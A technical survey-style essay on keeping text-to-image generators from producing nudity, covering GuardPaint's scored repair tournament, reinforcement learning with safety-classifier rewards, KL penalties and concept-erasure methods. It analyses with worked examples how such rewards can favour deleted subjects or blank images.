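The inpainter can produce a bad fill even after training, so GuardPaint generates five fills and scores them against the unedited picture. It uses the best one only if it passes separate tests of image quality and fidelity to the prompt. Dhoot and colleagues call this a guarded tournament. The tests can stop a grey patch or an empty kitchen from winning just because it is safe. The drawback is that when all five fills fail, GuardPaint keeps the picture it was trying to repair.

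### How a tournament works

The auditor's inputs are the unfinished picture, the prompt and the current denoising step. It was trained on 82,000 images that a larger vision-language model had labelled as safe, nudity or violence. When it detects a violation, GuardPaint finds the parts of the picture that contributed most to that result and turns them into a mask. The map used to find them has only 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the picture, so a mask can easily cover a small figure completely.

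A second, much smaller network then picks settings for five fills, such as the random seed, how closely the inpainter follows its prompt and how far to widen the mask. In the recommended setup, this happens only at the last two denoising steps. Images from earlier steps are harder to judge. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety classifiers built for finished images do little better than random guessing on partly denoised ones.

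Each fill gets a safety score $S$, a prompt fidelity score $F$, a perceptual quality score $P$ and a further factor $B$. Its utility is

$$u=\max(S-S_0-0.01,\;0)\times\mathbf 1[P\ge\tau_P]\times\mathbf 1[F\ge\tau_F]\times B,$$

where $S_0$ is the safety score of the unedited picture and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The tests on $P$ and $F$ are gates, so a fill that fails either one has a utility of zero.

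The thresholds change as the picture forms. With $t$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the quality threshold $\tau_P=0.40+0.25t$ rises from 0.40 to 0.65. The fidelity threshold is $\tau_F=0.30+0.30t$ until $t=0.85$, where it reaches about 0.55, and it then falls to 0.45 by the end. Dhoot and colleagues want the fidelity test to be strictest while the layout of the scene is settling, because a mismatched edit at that point can spoil the whole picture. They relax it afterwards because a good repair is supposed to differ from the prompt.

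### One tournament

Suppose the picture of the naked man in his kitchen has a safety score of 0.10, and $t=0.96$. The thresholds are then 0.64 for quality and about 0.48 for fidelity. The scores below are invented. $B$ measures how well the fill blends in at the edge of the mask.

| Fill | S | P | F | B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man clothed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Man clothed, visible seam | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
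| Flat grey fill | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Man removed | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Near copy of the original | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0 |

The grey fill has the highest safety score but fails the quality gate. The picture without the man looks fine but fails the fidelity gate, because the prompt asked for a man. The near copy passes both gates, but its safety gain of 0.01 equals the margin, so subtracting the margin leaves zero. The picture of the clothed man is therefore selected.

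The seam score lowers a fill's utility without ruling it out. It comes from LPIPS, the neural-network measure of visible difference, applied to a band extending eight pixels either side of the mask's edge:

$$B=e^{-5\,\bar d},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference from the unedited picture in that band. An average of 0.2 gives 0.37, as in the second row. The score covers only the edge, so a grey patch with carefully blended borders could do well on it.

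### Why the fidelity score must not learn about safety

The empty kitchen scores well on every measure except fidelity. If the fidelity score also rewarded safety, it would be higher for the fills it is meant to screen out.

Dhoot and colleagues therefore give the auditor separate output layers, called heads, for safety and fidelity. The fidelity head is trained on batches of images and prompts to score each image higher with its own prompt than with the others, and each prompt higher with its own image. This training uses no safety labels. If it did, the head might learn that safe pictures are good matches in general. The empty kitchen would then get a high fidelity score for the same reason that it gets a high safety score, and the fidelity test would add little.

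Work on text models supports keeping such scores separate. In *Pragma-VL* (2026), a reward model with a single head led to stock refusals for both harmful and legitimate requests, while a design that scored helpfulness and harmlessness in parallel did much better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) discusses ODIN, a method that trains one head for length and another for quality. On test data, the quality head's scores were almost uncorrelated with length.

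GuardPaint's separation is only partial, though, because both heads use the same image features. Safety training can still influence the fidelity score unless something stops it from changing those features.

### A deletion that passes

The fidelity head could also fail to detect that the man is gone. If it scored the empty kitchen 0.50 instead of 0.35, that fill would pass both gates with a utility of 0.86 × 0.92 = 0.79, higher than the clothed man's 0.62. Nothing else in the formula would stop it, because the kitchen is safe, looks good and has no visible seam.

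This kind of mistake is plausible. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) warns that CLIP and similar models often miss fine-grained mismatches between image and text, and adds two stricter measures for that reason. GuardPaint's fidelity head lets each part of the image interact with the words of the prompt, which may help, but it then averages over all 49 parts. A man who fills half the frame affects many of those parts, but a man in the background might affect only two or three, and a coarse mask is also more likely to cover him completely.

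As with any best-of-n selection, trying more fills also creates more chances for a mistake. Dhoot and colleagues found that extra fills reduced harmful output, with little further gain beyond five, but that result doesn't show how many of the additional repairs were deletions.

All scores above a gate's threshold also count the same. A fill with a fidelity of 0.49 and slightly better safety beats one with a fidelity of 0.90, other things being equal. The safety score may be higher when less skin shows, since Dhoot and colleagues suspect that the model that labelled their data too often marked harmless pictures, such as bikini photographs, as unsafe. A repair that gives a man shorts could therefore lose to one that gives him a heavy coat.

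### Conflicting versions of the rule

The formula above comes from the main text of the GuardPaint paper, but the appendix gives a different one. In the main text, $B$ is suppression confidence, the auditor's confidence that the violation is gone, while in the appendix it is the seam score used in the example. Using suppression confidence would make $B$ a second safety score. The formula would then favour removing the man even more strongly, and it would penalise a visible seam only if the seam lowered the quality score.

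The appendix formula also leaves out the safety gain, so a fill that passes both gates has utility $B$. With the invented scores, the near copy would then win with 0.99. However, the appendix labels the test on $P$ a "policy gate", so $P$ may stand for policy compliance there instead of perceptual quality. That reading would exclude the near copy, but the grey fill would pass with a utility of 0.30 and win any tournament without a better candidate.

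The paper's discussion of thresholds and its training equations also run the time scale in opposite directions. The example follows the discussion of thresholds, in the appendix, where $t=1$ is a finished picture. In the training equations, as in most research on diffusion models, a higher $t$ means more noise. Under that convention, a nearly finished picture has $t=0.04$, and the thresholds drop to 0.41 for quality and 0.31 for fidelity. The empty kitchen then passes with its fidelity score of 0.35 and wins the tournament, even though the fidelity head has made no mistake.

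The paper also gives conflicting formulas for how strongly GuardPaint mixes the winning fill into the picture. One gives the fill a weight of $1-t$ and another gives it $0.30+0.60t$, which come to 4% and 88% at $t=0.96$. With a weight of 4%, the tournament could choose a perfect repair and the man would still be almost entirely naked. The code presumably uses one consistent set of rules, but anyone rebuilding GuardPaint from the paper would have to guess which.

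### Damage after the tests

A repair that passes the gates can still lead to a poor final picture, because GuardPaint has to put it back into a partly denoised image. Dhoot and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. Adding fresh noise to the repair left sharp edges around it. Blending the clean repair straight into the noisy picture produced "flat, oversaturated patches", which is close to the failure the quality gate is meant to prevent. A third method computed a noisy version of the repair using the original prompt, which pulled the picture back towards the unsafe content.

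The method uses ten optimisation steps to adjust one of the generator's inputs so that the generator's prediction reproduces the repair. It hasn't been adapted to newer generators such as FLUX.1, which work differently, so an approximation is used for them. In failed cases on those models, the generator sometimes partly overrode an early repair after the quality and fidelity tests had been run on it, leaving a blurred or incoherent region.

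### When every repair fails

If all five fills have a utility of zero, GuardPaint continues with the original picture. Dhoot and colleagues call this a non-regression guard because it prevents a bad repair from making the picture worse, but they acknowledge that it doesn't make the picture safer. Stricter gates therefore block more grey patches but also let more images of naked men through unchanged.

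In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same choice in software by having language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check user permissions. In 14 cases, the current program was unsafe and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Going back to the original, correct program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current one restored it in none. When no earlier program passes the current tests, they recommend pausing until one does.

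A picture that was unsafe from the start has no safe earlier version to go back to, so the closest equivalent is to show no picture. Yang and colleagues' system does this by stopping generation as soon as it flags an unfinished image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker returns a black image with a message explaining why. A black image is a reasonable refusal, but it is a degenerate solution if someone counts it as a repair. Similarly, in one of its tests, *SafeEditor* counts an image as unsafe if it still isn't acceptable after three rounds of editing.

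Refusing after a false alarm blocks a harmless image. Ventura, in *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, complained of getting the black image for every prompt, including the tutorial's astronaut riding a horse. Someone in the thread disabled the filter. Keeping the original is the right choice after a false alarm, so a sensible compromise would be to keep it when the auditor's confidence is low and withhold it when confidence is high. The gates should determine only whether to use a repair, not whether to release the original.

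### How often repairs pass, and what changes

Dhoot and colleagues report acceptance rates for five generators under three limits on the number of corrections, with and without the network that picks the settings. The rates range from 50% to 100%, but each comes from only ten prompts. The 100% rate is ten accepted repairs in ten tournaments on FLUX.1, and one of the 50% rates is eight in sixteen on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

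Across all settings, 154 of 195 tournaments with the network (79%) and 149 of 201 without it (74%) ended in an accepted repair. The rest left the original picture in place, though some of the alarms that triggered them may have been false, and a later tournament may have repaired some of the pictures. A high acceptance rate isn't necessarily good, since looser gates would raise it.

The network's advantage may be small partly because of how it was trained. Like GRPO, its training rescales the scores within each group, so if only one fill scores above zero, that fill earns the same credit whether its utility is 0.6 or 0.006. The published training loss also includes a term meant to keep the five fills different from one another, but the term has the wrong sign and, as printed, would reward making them alike.

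GuardPaint reduces harmful output. The main metric is the share of adversarial prompts, written to get around safety measures, that still produce a harmful picture. Each row below covers one set of these prompts.

| Generator | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1 | 8.25% | 6.99% |
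| FLUX.1 | 4.25% | 2.44% |

The gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are large. The paper wrongly describes the SDXL result as "near zero". The figures without GuardPaint come from a published benchmark, not from new runs, so any difference in setup would affect the comparison.

Average prompt-match scores stayed within 0.05 of the undefended models' scores. That is reassuring about the typical image, but a few images with deleted people might barely change the average. Dhoot and colleagues don't report a run without the gates, so we don't know how many bad repairs the gates stopped.

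### One auditor for every decision

The auditor flags the image, marks the region, and supplies the safety and fidelity scores that decide which repair wins. If it doesn't detect nudity in an unusual style of painting, no tournament takes place. If it wrongly classifies a repair as having removed the violation, the same mistake raises that repair's score. The gates are separate tests, but they aren't independent, because they rely on the same auditor. Dhoot and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the auditor works could design pictures that it fails to flag.

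The results above are less exposed to this problem because they follow an outside benchmark with its own evaluation scripts. *ReVision* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) goes further. It edits finished pictures, using one model to find violations and separate detectors and human viewers to check the results. GuardPaint could do something similar during generation by having a different model approve the winning repair. The second model would also make mistakes, but a bad repair would be accepted only if both models missed the problem.

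## Training image generators with a safety classifier as the reward

GuardPaint repairs an image generator's pictures as they form, without changing the generator. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to train the generator itself to stop producing unsafe pictures, with a compliance check supplying the reward. The generator is never given a correct picture to copy and learns only from the scores of its own pictures.

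### From a verdict to an update

The generator makes several pictures for each of a list of risky prompts, and the compliance check scores them. To make the high scorers more likely, the program has to know how probable each picture was, so it adds a little random noise at every denoising step. The move from $z_t$ to $z_{t-1}$ is then a draw from a bell curve centred on the generator's prediction $\mu_\theta$, with log-probability

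$$\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)=-\frac{\|z_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const},$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\sigma_t$ the amount of noise. If a picture scores well, training shifts $\mu_\theta$ towards the steps that led to it. If it scores badly, training shifts $\mu_\theta$ away from them. In the standard version, all the steps behind a picture get the same credit. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, criticise this because early steps determine the layout of a picture and late ones only refine its details.

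Training programs usually reuse each batch of images for several updates. They multiply each step's credit by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the batch was made. They clip this ratio to a narrow range around 1 to limit how much one batch can change the model.

### ForceForget's reward

*ForceForget* uses this method to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its training prompts are just four words: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". In each round, the generator makes 32 pictures from them, and a classifier gives each picture a "Neutral" score and a "Porn" score. The safety reward is

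$$r_{\text{safe}}=1\times\text{Neutral}-2\times\text{Porn}.$$

This formula doesn't include the prompt, so a grey frame, a mountain lake and an empty room can all get the maximum reward of 1. The developers warn that training on the safety reward alone might produce arbitrary content.

A CLIP score for how well the picture matches the prompt would reward nudity here, because the prompt is "naked". *ForceForget* instead uses a second model to caption each picture and a filter to delete sexual words from the caption, so that "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair". CLIP then scores how well the picture matches the filtered caption and how well it matches a fixed phrase, "a photo of person wearing cloth". The sum of the two scores is the alignment reward.

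The caption match gives little protection against replacement, because the caption describes whatever the generator produced. An image of a lake, for example, matches "a lake surrounded by mountains" very well. Only the fixed phrase requires a person, and the generator could satisfy it with the same clothed person every time.

The scores below are invented, for four pictures that a generator might make from the prompt "naked".

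| Picture | Neutral | Porn | Safety reward | Caption match | Clothing match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey frame | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Mountain lake | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Clothed woman | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Naked woman | 0.05 | 0.90 | −1.75 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Adding the two raw rewards would give the lake the highest total, 1.44, and the clothed woman 1.39. CLIP scores vary so little that a slight difference in the classifier's confidence can outweigh differences between them. *ForceForget* therefore scales both rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. Scaling across these four pictures would give the clothed woman 1.94 and the lake 1.29, so the scaling matters as much as the choice of guardrail metric.

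### What each reward did alone

The developers also trained the generator with each reward separately. They measured the share of pictures from 931 sexual prompts that had no detected nudity, and the CLIP score of pictures from 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Epoch | Safety reward only: pass rate | CLIP score | Alignment reward only: pass rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 31.05 | 91.9% | 31.15 |
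| 20 | 90.1% | 30.64 | 92.5% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.7% | 30.26 | 93.6% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.2% | 21.16 | 93.5% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.1% | 29.84 | 93.9% | 31.01 |

When training uses only the safety reward, the CLIP score gradually falls, as expected. It drops sharply at epoch 40 but is almost back to normal ten epochs later. The drop could be due to one bad checkpoint or a misprint. Nothing in the pass rate indicates a problem.

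I find the right half of the table more surprising.

Training with the alignment reward, without any input from the safety classifier, produced a pass rate of 93.9%, compared with 78.3% for an untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts of the same kind. Specifying what to paint instead of nudity accounted for most of its removal.

The tests of different weights are harder to interpret. With equal weights on the two rewards, 98.0% of pictures passed. Doubling the weight on safety lowered that to 82.0%, although training on safety alone gave about 96%. Each setting seems to have been run only once, so chance may explain much of the difference.

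I2P is a public collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. On the full set, the finished model reduced detections of nude body parts from 810 to 38. Results on ordinary captions got somewhat worse, with the CLIP score falling from 31.33 to 30.53 and FID rising from 19.59 to 26.73. The developers also show harmless pictures that lost quality, and note that this kind of training can push a generator towards cartoons.

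In the test closest to image editing, the developers gave the model pictures of naked people to redraw. No nudity was detected in 96.4% of the results, compared with 28.6% for the next-best method. The developers give no preservation score for these pictures, so the figure would be the same if the people had vanished. Their experiments with objects show that a replacement can be very different from the original subject. A model trained not to draw English springers drew other dogs, which seems reasonable, but one trained not to draw churches produced something like prayer rugs.

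### A teddy bear and three detectors

Three Stanford students tried the same approach in 2025 on a harmless target, the teddy bear. Their reward was

$$g=0.2-\bar f+f_{\text{CLIP}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average confidence of three object detectors that the picture contains a teddy bear, and $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the match with the prompt.

When the prompt asks for a teddy bear, the CLIP term rewards drawing one and the detector term penalizes it. If the CLIP term is a plain cosine, it rarely gets far above 0.3, so it can't offset the penalty for a confident detection. It can still distinguish between two pictures that both avoid the detectors, such as a brown bear and a blank wall, which is what a guardrail metric needs to do here.

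Average detector confidence fell from 0.374 to 0.077, compared with 0.136 for Erased Stable Diffusion, which removes concepts without reinforcement learning. FID rose from 99 to about 119, compared with 127 for Erased Stable Diffusion. These averages don't show whether the teddy bears became other bears or disappeared. To keep the outputs varied, the students gave no credit to the worst pictures in each group and ranked the rest, and they report that this helped.

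### A collapse caused by the reward

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) observed a collapse in *SafeDiffusion-R1*. In one run, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,500 prompts describing nudity and rewarded it for making pictures that didn't match them, using the CLIP score multiplied by −1 as the reward. The generator learned to make blurred pictures with distorted colours and no recognisable structure, which match no prompt.

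Their other runs included ordinary prompts as well. The table gives the average nudity score on risky prompts, followed by two measures of quality.

| Reward | Nudity score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Same idea, plus a reward for matching 7,000 ordinary prompts | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
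| Steering reward, with the same 7,000 prompts | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The collapsed model easily beats the third model when judged by nudity score alone. The last two rows have almost the same image quality, which suggests that the ordinary prompts preserved quality and the steering reward made the images safer.

The steering reward doesn't use a safety classifier. It uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences. Kumar and colleagues average its vectors for a few safe phrases, subtract the average for a few unsafe ones, and rescale the result to get a "safe direction" $v$. If a prompt $z_T$ points away from $v$, they replace it with

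$$z_T'=\frac{z_T+0.5\,v}{\|z_T+0.5\,v\|}$$

and reward the picture for matching $z_T'$. The generator still receives the original prompt.

Suppose the prompt about the naked man in his kitchen has a cosine of −0.3 with the safe direction. Steering raises this to about +0.2, but the new target still has a cosine of 0.87 with the original prompt. A clothed man in a kitchen should therefore match the new target much better than a lake or a grey frame. This reward still depends on what the user asked for, unlike the plain safety reward.

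The choice of phrases in the reward strongly affects the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The paper's first figure tracks several versions of the reward through training. The original model scores 42.1. The best version of the reward raised the score to 48.8, with nudity in 0.5% of pictures, while a version with a long, varied list of safe phrases lowered it to 10.8.

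The appendix lists phrases such as "a delicious food photograph" and "a cute animal photo". A direction built from these phrases points away from people as well as nudity, which might explain the low score. But the appendix also links this list to the version that scored 48.8, so the explanation is uncertain.

Another version specified what to avoid but gave no real description of what was safe. It was worse overall than the main version, even though it had the fewest detections of nude body parts on I2P (15, compared with 31 for the main version and 646 for the original model). Q16, a broader classifier that also covers violence and harassment, flagged 33.4% of its pictures, compared with 18.1% of the main version's.

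The main version scored 47.8 on GenEval, but its training included more than 7,100 prompts in the style of that test. A version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.1. FID on ordinary captions rose from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues mostly blame the rise on training with generated pictures instead of photographs.

### Leaving the generator frozen

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, don't retrain the generator. They train a small network that watches the picture form and, at every fifth step, chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The program then changes the noise prediction to

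$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon-3\,a\,d,$$

where $d$ is the part of the prompt's influence that coincides with the influence of an unsafe prompt. The network controls only the strength of this correction. It can probably still damage a picture, but it has much less freedom to invent a degenerate solution than a generator whose weights are all open to training.

At each decision, the network earns a reward for lowering the estimated risk and pays two penalties:

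$$r_t=\lambda_t(\hat s_{\text{before}}-\hat s_{\text{after}})-0.001\,a^2-0.05\,\|z-z_{\text{base}}\|^2.$$

Here $\hat s$ is the estimated risk, $\lambda_t$ rises from 0.1 to 1 as the picture forms, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is the latent the generator would have produced without the correction. The finished picture receives a further reward for its aesthetic score and its match with the prompt, minus a penalty for any remaining unsafe content.

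Han and Lee partly credit the penalty on $a$ with keeping quality high, but with their published settings it never exceeds 0.001. The distance penalty could be far larger. It would be about 2 if each of the latent's 16,384 numbers changed by 0.05 and the code sums the squares as the formula does. They don't report a run without it.

The test used 647 I2P prompts held out of training, along with versions rewritten to get past safety measures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe images fell from 41% to 21% on the original prompts and from 49% to 17% on the rewritten ones. Those figures come from the same detectors that supplied the training reward. Q16, a classifier not used in training, showed similar drops, from 43% to 20% and from 51% to 18%.

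FID rose only from 14.4 to 15.8, and the CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. When Han and Lee removed the reward for the finished picture, FID reached 18.4 and the CLIP score fell to 0.27, while safety changed little. They describe that reward as preventing a collapse in quality, but they observed only a moderate decline without it.

### When the reward measures quality

A guardrail metric can also become an optimization target. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards that people use to measure image quality or how well an image matches its prompt, and tracked how its images changed.

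A reward based on human preference made colours more and more vivid until scenes looked unreal, and the model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. An object detector and a fine-tuned model judge both favoured simple scenes with the requested object in the middle. All the rewards allowed structural errors, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. Combining the preference reward with the detector made training steadier, but the pictures remained oversaturated.

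Their remedy is another reward, ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question, without retraining the model. In their test on pairs of sound and flawed pictures, ArtifactReward was 80% accurate, compared with 68% for the best existing reward.

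Adding it to the preference reward raised realism, as scored by GPT-4o, from 0.45 to 0.58. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. With the object detector, realism rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

A reward that penalises artefacts should help reduce the smears and malformed bodies that safety training can produce. It would do little to prevent deletion, because a well-rendered kitchen with the person removed has no artefacts to penalise.

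### What a distance penalty costs

The standard brake on all of these failures is the penalty for straying from the reference model, with which training maximises

$$\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own pictures, and $\beta$ sets the price.

If the reference model produces some kind of picture with probability $q$, the penalty for producing only that kind is at least $\beta\log(1/q)$. The penalty is high for rare pictures but finite whenever $q > 0$, so a large enough reward can outweigh it and make the generator collapse to that kind. Suppose a generator gets the prompt about the naked man in his kitchen and receives one point of reward for any safe picture. The probabilities below are invented.

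| New output | Probability in the reference model | Cost at β = 0.02 | Cost at β = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | 1 in 50 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Clothed man in kitchen | 1 in 200 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Grey frame | 1 in a trillion | 0.55 | 6.08 |

At the lower penalty, switching entirely to any of the three is worthwhile, even the grey frame. At the higher penalty, neither the grey frame nor clothing the man is worthwhile, and only the empty kitchen still is.

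The choice of reference model also matters. Kumar and colleagues estimate the distance as $(\rho-1)-\log\rho$, defining $\rho$ as the ratio between the current model and the version that generated the latest batch. If their code does the same, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how much it can change in total. That might be why the penalty didn't prevent their model's collapse, if the collapsed run used it. GuardPaint's hinge penalty has a different gap, since it is zero for small departures from its reference.

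Clipping has a similar limit, and its range can also end up off-centre. GRPO-Guard, as described by Liu and colleagues, reports that the probability ratios tend to fall below 1 during training, so a clipping range centred on 1 no longer works properly. The method recentres the ratios before clipping.

### Data and uncertainty

The usual penalty for diverging from the reference model is especially weak against a generator that stops drawing something. Suppose 30% of the reference model's pictures contain people, and training cuts that to 1 in 100,000. The divergence could be as low as 0.36, because it is averaged over the trained model's pictures, and almost none of those contain people.

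DDRL, another method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, reverses the comparison to $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, averaging over a fixed set of real data. If 30% of that data shows people, the same disappearance incurs a penalty of at least 2.84. Data regularisation therefore protects better against deletion, provided the data contains the subjects worth keeping. If the data also contains nudity, the penalty will pull the model back towards nudity too.

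GARDO, also in the survey, penalizes pictures that the reward model is uncertain about. The reasoning is that generators often get inflated scores from unfamiliar pictures, which the reward model scores unreliably. The penalty could help against pixel changes that fool a classifier, and perhaps against strange textures. It is unlikely to help with the empty kitchen, because a good classifier can pass that picture with confidence.

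## Removing nudity from a model and counting what a detector still finds

For most concept erasure methods, researchers use a classifier to test whether the erasure worked, rather than as a training reward. They give the altered generator risky prompts, usually from I2P, and run NudeNet, an open detector that marks exposed body parts, on the resulting pictures. The main result is the number of parts it finds. They also give the generator ordinary captions from MS-COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs, and compute FID and CLIP score on the pictures it generates.

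The quality measures don't cover the images that the risky prompts produce, so this design can miss a deleted subject or a ruined image. Suppose three altered generators all handle ordinary captions exactly as before. When asked for a naked man in his kitchen, one draws a clothed man, another draws an empty kitchen and the third draws coloured noise. All three get a nudity count of zero and the same FID and CLIP scores.

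### ErasePro: 180 detections or 224

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, present ErasePro, which calculates new weights for a generator directly, without training it on images. The user picks a target, such as "naked", and an anchor, which is the concept to put in its place. Certain layers of the generator multiply the numbers that represent the prompt by a weight matrix $W_0$. If $X$ holds the numbers for the target and $Y$ those for the anchor, ErasePro requires new weights $W$ that satisfy

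$$WX=W_0Y,$$

so that the layer treats the target exactly as it used to treat the anchor. Of all the weights that do this, it takes the ones closest to the original:

$$W=W_0+W_0(Y-X)(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Earlier methods of this kind, such as UCE, only bring $WX$ close to $W_0Y$, which can leave some of the target behind. ErasePro also spreads the edit over many layers, starting in the text encoder, so that the later layers need smaller changes. Chen and colleagues found that image quality suffers most when the later layers change.

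The formula makes the target behave like whatever anchor is chosen. In one test, Chen and colleagues mapped "man" to "dog", and a CLIP-based classifier then recognised no man in any of the pictures. A nudity count would be zero for pictures of dogs, so the edit would score as a complete success.

For prompts that mention nakedness outright, the anchor was "clothed", and here they did check what replaced the nudity. They used KID, a measure similar to FID, to compare the edited model's pictures from "naked" prompts with the original model's pictures from "clothed" prompts. The distance was 0.0019, compared with 0.0222 before the edit. Pictures of noise or empty rooms would be unlikely to score that low.

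Many I2P prompts imply nudity without naming it, so Chen and colleagues used a different edit for this test, mapping "nudity" to an empty prompt with no mention of clothes or people. They made a conservative version of the edit and an aggressive one that changes more layers. The table groups their detection counts by body part.

| Generator | Breasts, buttocks, genitals, anus | Feet, armpits, bellies | Total | FID on ordinary captions |
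|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 573 | 661 | 1,234 | 26.06 |
| Conservative ErasePro | 100 | 124 | 224 | 27.33 |
| Aggressive ErasePro | 72 | 108 | 180 | 29.64 |

The aggressive version leaves 44 fewer detections than the conservative one, but 16 of those 44 are feet, armpits and bellies, which can appear in any beach photograph. Its FID is also 2.3 points worse, so the stronger edit damaged ordinary pictures more. It may also have damaged the risky ones more, but the table includes no measure of that.

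Under the aggressive version, detections of feet fell 85%, from 129 to 19, almost as steep a drop as the 87% for the more explicit parts. This could be because more of the people are wearing shoes, or because fewer people appear in the pictures.

Totals like these are also hard to compare between papers. For the same original model on I2P, ForceForget reports 810 detections and SafeDiffusion-R1 reports 646. Much of the difference probably comes from which body parts researchers choose to count and how confident they require the detector to be. One picture can also contribute several detections, so the total isn't the number of unsafe pictures.

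### Damage that reaches ordinary captions

Tests on ordinary captions can expose some bad erasure, because severe damage to a generator tends to affect all its images. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested existing safety methods on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. SalUn, one of these methods, reduced nudity detections from 1,070 to zero. On ordinary captions, however, its FID worsened from the original model's 58.03 to 80.27, and its score for matching the caption fell from 0.70 to 0.42.

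In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) got a similar result when they trained the first block of a text encoder to respond to nudity with random directions. The share of unsafe pictures fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. In *ScaleErasure*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) normally correct only the parts of a picture related to nudity. When they corrected the whole picture, the unsafe share fell from 9.99% to 3.65%, but FID rose from 2.91 to 73.11.

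In each of these comparisons, the generator with the best safety result was also the most damaged. The usual test, which uses ordinary captions, caught the damage because it had spread to harmless prompts. But researchers want methods that change only the response to risky prompts, and the closer a method comes to this, the less the test shows about what those prompts now produce.

### Measuring the risky pictures themselves

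A few papers do examine the pictures from risky prompts. Wang and colleagues measure how much each one differs from what the original generator drew. Their generator, Infinity, draws a very coarse version of the picture first and then adds finer and finer detail. ScaleErasure steps in at the intermediate stages. In the places it links to nudity, it replaces the generator's usual scores for what to draw next with

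$$\ell=\ell_{\varnothing}+\beta\,(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where the three terms on the right are the scores given no prompt, a safe concept and an unsafe concept. The safe concept helps with removal as well as replacement. When Wang and colleagues kept the push away from the unsafe concept but used the original prompt instead of the safe concept, the share of unsafe pictures doubled to 20.5%.

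They report two measures of preservation. Structural distance uses features from a vision network to compare the overall layout of two pictures, and lower is better. Background PSNR compares their background pixels, and higher is better. The table also covers Erased Stable Diffusion and two settings of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a model away from unsafe concepts during generation. Wang and colleagues adapted both methods to Infinity.

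| Method | Detections | Structural distance | Background PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,042 | – | – |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 296 | 89.55 | 10.18 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 744 | 48.65 | 18.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 474 | 67.26 | 15.94 |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | 58.24 | 17.27 |

ScaleErasure's PSNR of 17.27 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full brightness range, and Erased Stable Diffusion's 10.18 corresponds to about 31%. ScaleErasure therefore preserves the background much better, and it also leaves fewer detections. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scores best on both preservation measures, but so would an unedited copy, and this setting leaves 744 detections.

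Background PSNR can't detect a deleted person because it measures only the background. An empty beach with the same sand and sky could get an excellent score. Structural distance should rise when a large figure vanishes, but it may also rise when the edit only adds a coat.

Li and colleagues instead measure the content of the picture. Their method, Detect-and-Guide, uses the generator's attention to the words "nude person" to find where a naked body is forming, then steers the picture away from nudity mainly in that region. They needed only five unsafe pictures and three safe ones to tune the search. They put the words "Safe Generation:" before each risky prompt and have a vision-language model score how well the picture matches the combined text. Detect-and-Guide came second on this score.

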